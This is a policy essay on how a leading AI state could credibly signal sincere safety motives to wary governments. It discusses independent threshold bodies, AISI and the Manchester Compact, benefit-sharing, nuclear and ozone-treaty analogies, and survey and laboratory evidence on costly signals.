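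An independent body also needs data that the leading state controls. Britain's AISI has tested American models before their release since soon after its founding in 2023, and it is one of the most capable testers in the world. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes another reason, that "they're American companies".

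The administration dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American stance on international work on AI safety. The episode still showed other governments that Washington could cut off a close ally's testers with a request to two companies. A treaty body would need its members to write a right of access into their laws, and it would need a rule for cases where a government blocks that access. For example, it could treat any model it could not examine as above the threshold.

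Finally, the body's decisions have to be binding. A leading state gives up almost nothing by listening to advice, so even a government whose real motive was protectionism would gladly set up an advisory panel. Governments also have honest reasons to dislike binding decisions. Finke points out that an expert council might weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the governments it served, or be more cautious than any of them. Finke would therefore let the organisation propose conditions but leave the final agreement to its members.

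### Safety institutes, scientific panels and a council of two

Existing bodies have either broad membership or good access to models, and none can set a binding threshold. The UN's scientific panel, which the United States voted against, has members from every region who serve as individuals rather than as government delegates. It assesses published research and writes reports that don't recommend particular policies. The *International AI Safety Report*, which AISI published in 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, does similar work. Neither project has inspectors or a right to see unreleased models.

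National safety institutes have skilled staff and, in Britain and the United States, some access to unreleased models. About ten countries besides Britain have set up similar bodies. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would join such institutes in a network. Above a threshold of computing power, the network would oversee audits of a developer's models, security and management, and it could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

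Scher and colleagues propose that fewer countries make the decisions. An executive council would govern their agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. They argue that the agreement can be changed faster if few countries have to approve.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Can see unreleased models | Can stop a training run |
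|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | No | No |
| AISI | British government | Yes, if companies agree | No |
| Network proposed by Scholefield and colleagues | National governments, through their institutes | Yes, through audits | Yes |
| Council proposed by Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese governments at first | Yes, through monitoring | Yes |

For the American government, joining either proposed body would be a far stronger signal than funding a panel, but the two bodies would reassure different audiences. The council would give China as much say as the United States, but Brazil would have no vote. A network would include more countries, but neither China nor Brazil was a founding member of the international network that safety institutes formed in 2024. Unless both joined the new network on equal terms, they could see it as a group of American allies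 with the power to pause their projects.

On September 22, 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called on UN members to consider a new international body, which would be stronger than a panel. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that it would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds of capability. The power to convene states is much weaker than the power to stop a developer. Signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The call therefore shows demand for such a body mainly among countries that would not have to give up a lead to create it.

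### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain was preparing its own plan at the time, which may be why it did not sign the call. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain that week as an honest broker for a global agreement. In 2027 Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Brazil.

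Burnham set out the plan on November 30 and named it the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it rests on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
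- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That could help a government such as Brazil's, which has few specialists who can check what American companies tell it.

As announced, the Compact contains no threshold, no expiry date and no body with power over developers. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on companies. A protectionist state could agree to all four guardrails and keep its lead, so signing would be weak evidence of its motives. The third guardrail could become more demanding if the members let foreign experts do the checking and agreed on what would happen after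 a bad result.

Britain also plans to seek international safeguards before binding itself with dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes practical sense because a British law alone would not reach most frontier developers. But Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and a law that opened it to foreign inspectors would have given Burnham evidence of sincerity to show sceptics.

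### Why governments would doubt the body

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it, but Chinese officials may disagree. AISI belongs to the government of a close American ally and depends on American companies for models to test. Chinese officials saw Washington interrupt that supply in September. They might accept AISI's technical methods, which anyone can examine, but refuse to let it decide whether a Chinese laboratory had crossed a threshold.

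Brazil would have doubts about any body outside the United Nations, where President Lula wants the rules made, but a body inside it would alarm Washington. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September, before G20 talks in North Carolina, that the United States would urge the group to create no new institutions for governing AI. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), which summarises an analysis by Politico, lists American reservations and Chinese ambitions among the obstacles to Burnham's plan.

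A sincere American government could also refuse to let an independent body set the threshold, fearing that most of the board's members would want the United States to lose its lead. These members might set the threshold low for that reason alone, or leave it too high because they did not take the danger seriously.

Finding independent experts is also difficult, because many of the people best able to judge frontier models work, or used to work, for the few companies that build them, most of which are American. A board might misjudge the danger without these people, but governments such as China's and Brazil's would see a board full of them as the industry regulating itself.

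Commercial arbitration offers one way to choose board members when the parties distrust each other. Each side receives the same long list of qualified people and strikes out those it cannot accept, and the panel is drawn from the remaining names. If the United States, China and a group of other countries each had the same number of strikes, none of them could fill the board with its supporters. A leading state that agreed to this would also have to accept that the others would strike some of its own candidates.

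## Technology transfer and benefit-sharing

Equal caps, expiry dates and independent boards restrict what a leading state can do with its lead. The state could also share some of the rewards of that lead with countries that accept its limits. In the opening example, Washington might offer Brazil chips, cheap use of American models, or part of the licensed companies' profits in return for its signature.

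An offer like this might persuade the Brazilian government of Washington's good faith, because a protectionist state would not have made it. Or it might simply make the treaty worth more to Brazil, whatever Washington's motives are, and that can be enough for Brazil to sign. Suppose a reliable United States would bring Brazil a gain of 10 and an unreliable one a loss of 20. By Martin's formula, Brazil should sign only if it is at least 67 percent sure that the United States is reliable, and the equal cap raised its estimate to just 56 percent. If Brazil also receives a payment worth 5 when it signs, the possible gain rises to 15 and the possible loss falls to 15. The threshold drops to 50 percent, which is below Brazil's unchanged estimate, so Brazil should sign.

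The payment works only if the United States cannot take it back. If an unreliable United States could cancel it, Brazil's possible loss would still be 20, the threshold would be 57 percent, and Brazil would narrowly refuse.

### What a leading state could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts ways of sharing AI's benefits by stage of production. The report, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers the resources that go into AI, the finished systems, and the money those systems earn.

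| Approach | How it could work | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources | Pools of computing power, subsidised cloud services, open data, training for engineers | Leading developers have fewer chips and skilled people | Recipients build dangerous systems or join the race |
| Sharing access | Free models, public subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries | Running costs and lost revenue | People misuse the systems, or countries come to depend on a supplier that can cut them off |
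| Sharing profits | Company pledges, foreign aid paid from taxes on AI, a global fund | Shareholders or taxpayers receive less | Donors stop paying, or the money does not reach the people it is for |

Several states could share a pool of chips, as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. Cloud services are easier to adjust than chip shipments because the provider can expand or withdraw access as needed. No single resource is much use by itself, though. Chips need engineers and electricity, and cloud services need reliable internet access, which about a third of the world's people lack. Trained researchers may also leave. Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reported to have stayed there in 2022.

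Countries that receive finished AI systems don't have to pay to build their own, but using them can still be expensive. In January 2025, a year's subscription to ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise access, much as donors subsidise vaccines.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since a country can spend it on schools or power lines if it needs those more than AI. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, companies would promise to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. They would make the promise before knowing whether they would ever earn that much. The promise is therefore easier to obtain but a weak signal, because a company that thinks it will never reach the threshold gives up nothing. OpenAI had a similar arrangement,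 which capped investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that leading states may have selfish reasons to share. They list economic development and national self-determination as possible motives, but also winning allies, market share and support for a state's own approach to AI governance. The last three motives would appeal to a protectionist state, so sharing alone is poor evidence that a state's safety motives are sincere.

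### Which gifts a protectionist state would refuse

Giving away frontier technology looks like a powerful signal because it directly destroys the lead. In the earlier example, the lead was worth 12 to either kind of state, and being believed was worth 10. A protectionist state would therefore refuse to give its rivals its best chips and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run), because it would end up 2 worse off.

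If a state hands over its most powerful models, it loses its lead whether its motives are sincere or protectionist. A sincere state also increases the danger it fears, because more people could misuse the models. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to either state and losing the lead is a loss of 12. The protectionist state would end up 2 worse off by handing over the technology. If the extra danger counts as a further loss of 6 for the sincere state, it would end up 8 worse off and have even more reason to refuse. If being believed were worth 13, only the protectionist state would hand over the technology. A government that gives away its most powerful models therefore shows mainly that it is not very worried about what others will do with them.

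Technology transfers can also speed up the AI race. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling work in which sharing technology narrows the gap between states and leads the one behind to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out. Medical models, defensive security tools and older chips are safer to share. A state gives up little by sharing them whether or not its safety motives are sincere, so doing so is weak evidence of sincerity, but it may still give other states enough reason to sign a treaty.

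Sharing profits adds no such danger, and it can reveal a state's motive if the treaty ties the sharing to the restriction. Suppose the closed list of licences brings the leading state's companies extra profits of 8, while inspections and other duties cost the state 5. The list also reduces the danger, and a sincere state values that reduction at 6. Both kinds of state would propose this treaty, since the protectionist one gains 3 and the sincere one gains 9. If the treaty also sent three-quarters of the extra profits to the countries without licences, the protectionist state would lose 3 and no longer want the treaty, while the sincere state would still gain 3.

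Unlike the flat payment in the earlier example, a fixed payment of 6 would have the same effect here, because the sincere state gains more from the treaty itself. The advantage of a share is that it grows with the profits from the licences, which nobody can know in advance.

The test is weaker if a protectionist state wants power as well as money. In this example, such a state would still sign if it valued its military or political advantage at more than 3. Sharing profits would then show the Brazilian government only that Washington was not acting mainly for its companies.

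A leading state could instead let other countries use its strongest models over the internet, while the developer keeps the weights and monitors for misuse. A sincere state gives up much less this way than by handing over the weights. But a protectionist state also gives up little, and may even benefit. If Brazilian hospitals and tax offices came to rely on an American model, the US government could threaten to cut off access in a dispute with Brazil. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around such help may be worse off when the help stops than if it had never received it.

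Washington already intervenes in access to American models, so the threat is more than theoretical. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* that access to Anthropic's model resumed in June after the Commerce Secretary decided that it had suitable safeguards. The block may have been a sensible precaution, but a foreign hospital relying on the model would still have had to find another.

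A treaty could make access harder to withdraw by allowing a cut-off only after an independent body had found misuse. It could also place a copy of an older, well-tested model with a trusted host, which would release it to Brazil if Washington cut off service without cause. A sincere state would accept some risk of theft or misuse under this arrangement, while a protectionist state would lose the power to threaten a cut-off, which was much of its reason for making the offer.

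### The nuclear bargain

In 1946 the United States offered to share nuclear technology in return for restraint. Its proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have put an international body in control of all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

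President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more generous approach, known as Atoms for Peace, in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The United States then offered friendly countries up to $350,000 each towards a research reactor. Over the years it exported about 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium to some 30 countries, mostly as reactor fuel.

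The Atoms for Peace programme required little sacrifice from the United States. Customers needed American fuel, American companies hoped to sell them power stations, and the US government wanted to win friends before the Soviet Union did. The programme also showed why a state that sincerely fears a technology might hesitate to share it. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, which contained American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and called the test a peaceful explosion.

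By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty had turned sharing into a legal promise. Johnson's 1967 inspection offer responded to the complaint that safeguards would burden only the non-nuclear states. To address the fear that these states would miss out on nuclear power, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It sets no amount, deadline or penalty.

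After the Indian test, seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on stricter export rules. The group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published guidelines in 1978 that urged restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or recovering plutonium. The suppliers had reason for concern, because these plants can make material for bombs as well as fuel. But many developing countries thought the suppliers had rewritten Article IV without asking them. Their resentment grew in 2008, when the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its main restriction, although India had never joined the treaty.

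Brazil's experience in the 1970s closely resembles the AI example. It bought its first nuclear power station from the American company Westinghouse and expected to run it and later ones on American fuel. In 1974 the United States stopped guaranteeing fuel for the next two reactors. Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to supply up to eight reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and recover plutonium. Washington pressed both governments to give up the sensitive parts of the deal. It said it feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and had good reason to, but an American company had also just lost the business, so the Brazilian government could not tell which mattered more to Washington.

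Most of the German reactors were never finished. Brazil started its own secret programme to enrich uranium and announced in 1987 that it had succeeded. It did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1998, so the commitments in Article IV had not applied to it. Withdrawing help in order to slow the spread of the technology had given Brazil another reason to develop it alone.

Proposals for AI often copy the nuclear bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an international agency to check each country's rules for frontier developers, and an agreement allowing only countries with approved rules to import advanced chips. Under "Chips for Peace", another plan Hatz describes, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits widely, and jointly restrict supplies to non-members. Hatz notes the criticism that such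 clubs of advanced states could deepen the divide between countries, as the nuclear regime did.

Whether chips are a reward under these plans depends on what a country could buy before. If Brazil could already import them freely, offering it continued access in return for its signature would be a threat to cut off its supply. Dennis and colleagues describe the same tactic, in which a leading state first restricts a technology that would have spread through trade and then offers to relax the restriction in exchange for a deal that preserves its advantage.

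### What China and India asked for in the ozone talks

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly those used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Developing countries had reason to distrust it because rich countries had released most of the chemicals, and a few Western companies, led by DuPont in the United States, were best placed to sell the substitutes. The protocol allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year to delay their cuts by ten years, but it made only vague promises of help. China and India, which had more than a third of the world's people and expected to buy many refrigerators, did not join.

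At a conference in London in March 1989, China called for an international fund that rich countries would pay for. India wanted a guarantee that its companies would get the new technology, since a patent owner could otherwise charge any price or refuse to sell. The United States opposed a new fund until June 1990, when it agreed on condition that the fund would not set a precedent for other environmental problems.

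The amended protocol created a fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries incurred by giving up the chemicals. The fund would receive $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if both China and India joined the protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

India wanted compulsory transfer of technology, but members promised only to take every practicable step to provide it on fair terms. The owner of one leading substitute reportedly asked an Indian company for $25 million. Under the amended text, however, members recognized that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. A developing country that did not receive them could notify the other members and would face no penalty procedure until they had met to decide what to do.

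| | Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol fund |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology | The agreed extra costs of complying |
| Money | Voluntary payments to the IAEA's cooperation fund, recently about €90 million a year | Contributions on a fixed scale, $965 million for 2024–26 |
| Who decides | Each supplier decides what to export | Seven developed and seven developing countries, with a majority needed in each group |
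| If help does not arrive | No specific remedy | The recipient can report it and is shielded from penalties in the meantime |

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund was poor evidence of American motives. The United States contributed about a quarter of the money, at most some $60 million over the first three years, and a government that only wanted to help DuPont would have spent that much to open the huge Chinese and Indian markets to substitutes for the banned chemicals. China and India did not need to decide whether the United States was sincere, because the fund covered much of their cost of joining and they had a say in how the money was spent. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and its parties have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it originally set out to control.

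Other reasons besides money were that the protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and that substitutes became cheaper. Paying countries also did not remove the need to check on them. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close the factories that made the best-known group of these chemicals, but scientists who measured the atmosphere later traced new emissions of one of them to eastern China.

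In AI, a similar fund would probably do more for Brazil than for China. Accountants can estimate the cost of giving up a coolant, and a country that uses the substitute does not become weaker. Brazil might name a price for waiting ten years to have its own frontier developer, but China regards frontier AI as a source of national power, and no fund of this size could compensate it for permanent second place.

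### American exports and Chinese open models

The main American programme for spreading AI sells the technology rather than giving it away. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data, models, security and AI applications for foreign buyers, and American officials present the chosen packages abroad, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials expected. The government chose a first group of 33 packages and was to begin accepting applications on November 30 for particular foreign deals, according to Cailian Press's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

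American officials have presented the exports as a way to stay ahead, not as a sacrifice. According to the executive order, quoted by CyberScoop, the exports should help "secure our continued technological dominance". David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, called the programme part of "a race America has to win" (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Winter-Levy and Tawil, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), worry that the government may merely approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If so, the sales show even less about motive, because a state signals nothing by allowing deals that did not need its help.

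The deals can still be large. In November the United States agreed to let Qatar import chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence). Qatar will pay for its chips and is not a rival for the lead, so a protectionist state would have little reason to refuse the sale.

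Brazil received different treatment the same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolished the three-tier rule but required a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The bureau, which runs American export controls, says these countries pose a higher risk of chips being diverted to unauthorised users. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies do not need the licence if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo with advanced chips more easily than a Brazilian competitor can.

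Both motives could explain the exemption. Washington can supervise American companies more easily, which matters if the aim is to stop smuggling to China. The exemption would also let those companies take customers from Brazilian companies that could not get chips. The United States could give the Brazilian government better evidence of its motive by offering the same exemption to any Brazilian company that accepted the same reporting requirements. A state worried only about smuggling would lose little by making this offer, but one protecting its cloud companies would lose the advantage it wanted.

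American aid has been much smaller than American sales. The Biden administration's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million to train people and widen access in developing countries, an amount that even a protectionist government could easily afford. By comparison, Dennis and colleagues give estimated computing costs of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra.

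Politics also limits generosity with chips. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, complained in November that the Commerce Department was endangering the American lead by failing to enforce its own controls, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). A president who gave chips away would face much harsher criticism.

China's offers emphasise cooperation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists "shared benefits" among its principles and includes help with infrastructure and access to AI products for poorer countries. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their strongest models. For the Brazilian government, a downloaded model has a clear advantage over an American subscription because no one in China can switch it off. A Brazilian company can adapt the model and run it on its own machines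 for as long as it likes.

This makes open weights a good payment, in the sense of the earlier calculation, but not a good signal of concern about safety. A government that was very worried about misuse would hesitate to let its companies publish models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Publishing them also wins users, some of whom may later buy Chinese cloud services or chips. The same reasoning applies to Meta's Llama models, which users in more than 150 countries have downloaded hundreds of millions of times. Future releases are less certain, since a company can stop publishing its models once it has enough users.

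### Whether sharing preserves the hierarchy

Critics doubt that leading states will share anything that would make other countries their equals. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect sharing to keep concentrating power in the United States and China, and warn that it may in practice leave recipients dependent. They point to global health, where poorer countries supply genetic material for research but often receive little of the resulting products. They also cite space, where a treaty promises exploration for the benefit of all humankind but most countries have gained little.

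Their alternative is for recipients to bargain harder. India, for instance, is OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand the means to build its own frontier systems in return for access to its customers. A group of countries acting together would have more leverage. Joining such a group would suit Brazil, which is a large market but has little else that the American AI companies need.

The criticism applies most to gifts, which the giver can shrink, delay or attach conditions to. The ozone fund shows that a transfer can be less one-sided if a treaty fixes the contributions and the recipients help decide how to spend them. Gifts have a worse record. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' decades-old target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid.

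A fund could also hold its share of the benefits in advance. Dennis and colleagues discuss an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends to other countries. The shares would gain value as AI did, which would partly solve the problem Patell and Guest raised, that a deposit can become trivial to a state that has grown much richer. The United States could still pass a law to seize the shares, but it would have to act openly and would frighten other foreign investors in the same companies.

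Even an automatic payment does not enable the recipient to build AI. India argued in 1989 that money alone would leave it buying technology from the same few companies, and a Brazilian government that wants its own developer could make the same argument about a share of American profits. The payments would not open the closed list to new developers. To address that complaint, the treaty would need to reserve licences for countries without one, or let the list lapse on a set date.

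The treaty could also make the restriction depend on the payment. If the money did not arrive one year, Brazil's duty to respect the closed list would be suspended until it did. A protectionist state could then not stop paying and keep its advantage. A sincere state might find this condition hard to accept, because a budget dispute in Congress could free dozens of countries from a limit the state considered essential to safety. It could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, or the treaty could suspend only the licence rules and leave the common safety standards in force.

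## Whether wary governments change their minds when they see costly restraint

A leading state can give up part of its lead, or share the profits from it, without persuading other governments that its motives are sincere. The worked examples so far assumed that the Brazilian government would correctly revise its estimate of American motives after each sacrifice. Researchers have used surveys and laboratory games to test how people respond to costly signals. Most of these experiments concern threats of war, and only a few concern promises of restraint, which are more relevant to AI limits.

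### Experiments on threats

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments in which one player, the sender, tried to deter another, the receiver. Some senders were randomly assigned high resolve, meaning a good reason to carry out their threats. These senders were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not back down as often as the senders expected. A threat that cost nothing deterred 51 percent of receivers in an online game and 56 percent in a laboratory game with participants from MIT. Receivers were no more likely to yield when the sender had paid 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which in theory was enough to distinguish resolute senders from bluffers.

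If governments behave similarly, a leading state will tend to overestimate how much its sacrifices persuade others. American officials would remember the concessions they had to win from Congress, while Brazilian officials would see only the result.

Quek later compared the four kinds of cost in a December 2017 survey of 1,707 American adults. Everyone read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. Each person then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

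| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs all made the threat clearly more credible than no cost did, but the difference for high installment costs could be due to chance. Average credibility was slightly lower with a low cost than with none for every kind except reducible costs, although these differences could also be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal weak resolve, because a determined sender would have accepted a higher cost. A modest American concession on AI might likewise fail to convince other governments.

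The table's first column is a reason to be cautious about the rest. All four versions in that column describe a threat that is free to make, yet their scores differ by as much as 1.34 points. The wording alone therefore had a larger effect than a high cost did for three of the four kinds of signal. Reducible costs produced the largest gain partly because they started from the lowest score. At high cost, they scored about the same as tying hands.

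Experienced politicians also respond to costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament, along with members of the public. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a state seem more resolved to both groups. But the politicians differed widely in how much they believed the signals, and these differences were explained by their general outlook on foreign policy, not by their military or political experience. A signal that persuades one Brazilian government might therefore fail to persuade the next, even if both have equally competent advisers.

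Officials also usually assess signals as a group. In a large experiment, Kertzer and other researchers found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less in response to new information. If this applies to judgements of sincerity too, a cabinet that begins by distrusting the United States may be harder to persuade than its members would be separately.

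A threat or promise can tie a leader's hands only if foreigners believe that voters or other domestic groups would punish the leader for breaking it. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* tested this with 1,404 Americans, who expected a foreign leader to be punished at home for backing down from a threat, and about equally in a dictatorship and a democracy. To Americans, then, Chinese leaders might seem about as able to tie their hands in public as American leaders.

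Experiments can isolate one kind of cost, which is rarely possible in diplomacy. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) examined the examples that international relations scholars commonly give and found almost no clear cases of a pure sunk-cost signal. Governments mostly spend money on things they also want for other reasons, so a suspicious observer can explain the expense another way.

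Threats also differ from promises, which probably makes these results too optimistic for AI limits. People who suspect a foreign government of hostility already tend to believe its threats, so a costly threat confirms what they expect. The same suspicion makes them doubt a promise of restraint, and the cost of the promise has to overcome that doubt.

### Experiments on reassurance

Yoder and Haynes tested reassurance directly by having 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's two-meeting game for money. The researchers told each player whether they were benign or hostile and how likely their partner was to be benign (one-third, one-half or two-thirds). The stakes of the first meeting ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second. The sessions produced 8,046 observations.

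The signals worked as Kydd's model predicts. When the early stakes were a fifth of the later ones, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves in the first meeting, so cooperation revealed little. That share rose to nearly 85 percent when the early stakes were double the later ones. Players' trust also rose more after a partner had cooperated at higher stakes.

But benign players cooperated with each other much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the model predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second meeting. The highest observed rate was 54 percent, and it required high initial trust. With low initial trust, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second meeting, even at the intermediate stakes that should have suited them best.

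This caution was expensive. When trust was high and early stakes were 60 percent of the later ones, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating first and only $0.65 by refusing. Benign players who refused when cooperation would have paid also learned less from their partners. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points after they saw a partner cooperate, compared with 25 points for those who had cooperated themselves. They then guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators.

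A similar bias could keep Brazil from signing. In the earlier calculation, an equal cap raised the Brazilian government's estimate of American sincerity from 30 to 56 percent. If the government responded only three-quarters as strongly, roughly the ratio between those two groups of players, its estimate would end up just below the 50 percent it needs to sign.

Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may reason better than students do. Officials also have a harder task, because nobody tells them the exact chance that a foreign government is benign, and they can lose much more than a dollar.

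In surveys, larger concessions also win more support for reciprocating, particularly if they change the balance of power. In spring 2021, researchers asked about 4,600 Americans to imagine that a Russian leader had closed some military bases in the Arctic and called for better relations. In one version, Russia began as the stronger power there, with nine bases to the American seven. When it closed one base, 18 percent of respondents wanted the United States to close some of its own, compared with 44 percent when it closed seven. In the other version, the United States began as the stronger power, and a larger Russian concession raised support only from 37 to 45 percent.

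Respondents were about 30 percentage points more likely to think that a Russian leader wanted peace if that leader had a reputation for favouring diplomacy over force. Larger concessions did not significantly reduce this gap. When the concession left Russia stronger, belief in the leader's sincerity had little effect on what respondents wanted to do. They were wary of depending on the restraint of a more powerful state even if they thought its leader meant well. Brazil and most other countries would depend on the United States in the same way.

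Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, measured one penalty for breaking a promise of restraint, which is damage to a state's reputation abroad. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan was planning a massive military build-up. Half also learned that the build-up could count as breaking an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All the participants then rated the credibility of that country's future commitments from 1 to 4.

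News of the broken commitment reduced China's score by 0.40 points and Japan's by only 0.16. Americans seem to have judged a rival more harshly than an ally for the same conduct. If this holds elsewhere, the Chinese public would judge an American breach more harshly than the British public would.

The penalty was also narrow, as Takei found no significant fall in respondents' willingness to work with either government. This is encouraging for cooperation between distrustful states, but it means a government may lose little by breaking a promise. The experiment also began after the promise had been broken, so it did not test whether the risk of losing a good reputation makes a new promise more believable.

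An earlier experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, is some evidence that a good record helps. Respondents considered a crisis in which China made a demand and promised to hold back if the United States gave way. Learning that China had broken promises in another dispute lowered the credibility of the new promise by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Takei points out that the version with broken promises also described China as more aggressive in the past, so the broken promises may not explain the whole effect.

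The evidence on whether leaders are punished at home for breaking promises is mixed. Takei reviews two studies in which Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. When Takei and a colleague repeated one of the studies, they did not find the effect, which fits Patell and Guest's doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival.

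### How earlier beliefs colour a concession

People tend to accept evidence that supports what they already think and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) studied its effect on costly signals through two survey experiments with members of the American public, based on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Views improved most after a costly concession among people who had needed the least reassurance, so the concessions pushed opinions further apart.

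In a hypothetical example, two Brazilian officials disagree about whether the United States' safety motives are sincere. One puts the chance at 80 percent and the other at 30 percent. Both expect 90 percent of sincere states and 30 percent of protectionist ones to adopt an equal cap. If the United States adopts it, their estimates rise to 92 and 56 percent under Bayes' rule, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 36.

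Now suppose the sceptical official reacts to the cap by deciding that it must be easier to fake than it looked, and that 80 percent of protectionist states would adopt it. That official's estimate rises only to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

The gap between the two officials grows to about 60 points, although both become slightly more trusting. If the second official were a little more suspicious, they could dismiss the cap entirely, much as some Chinese commentators in September 2026 saw both a call for an American slowdown and a refusal to slow down as attempts to contain China.

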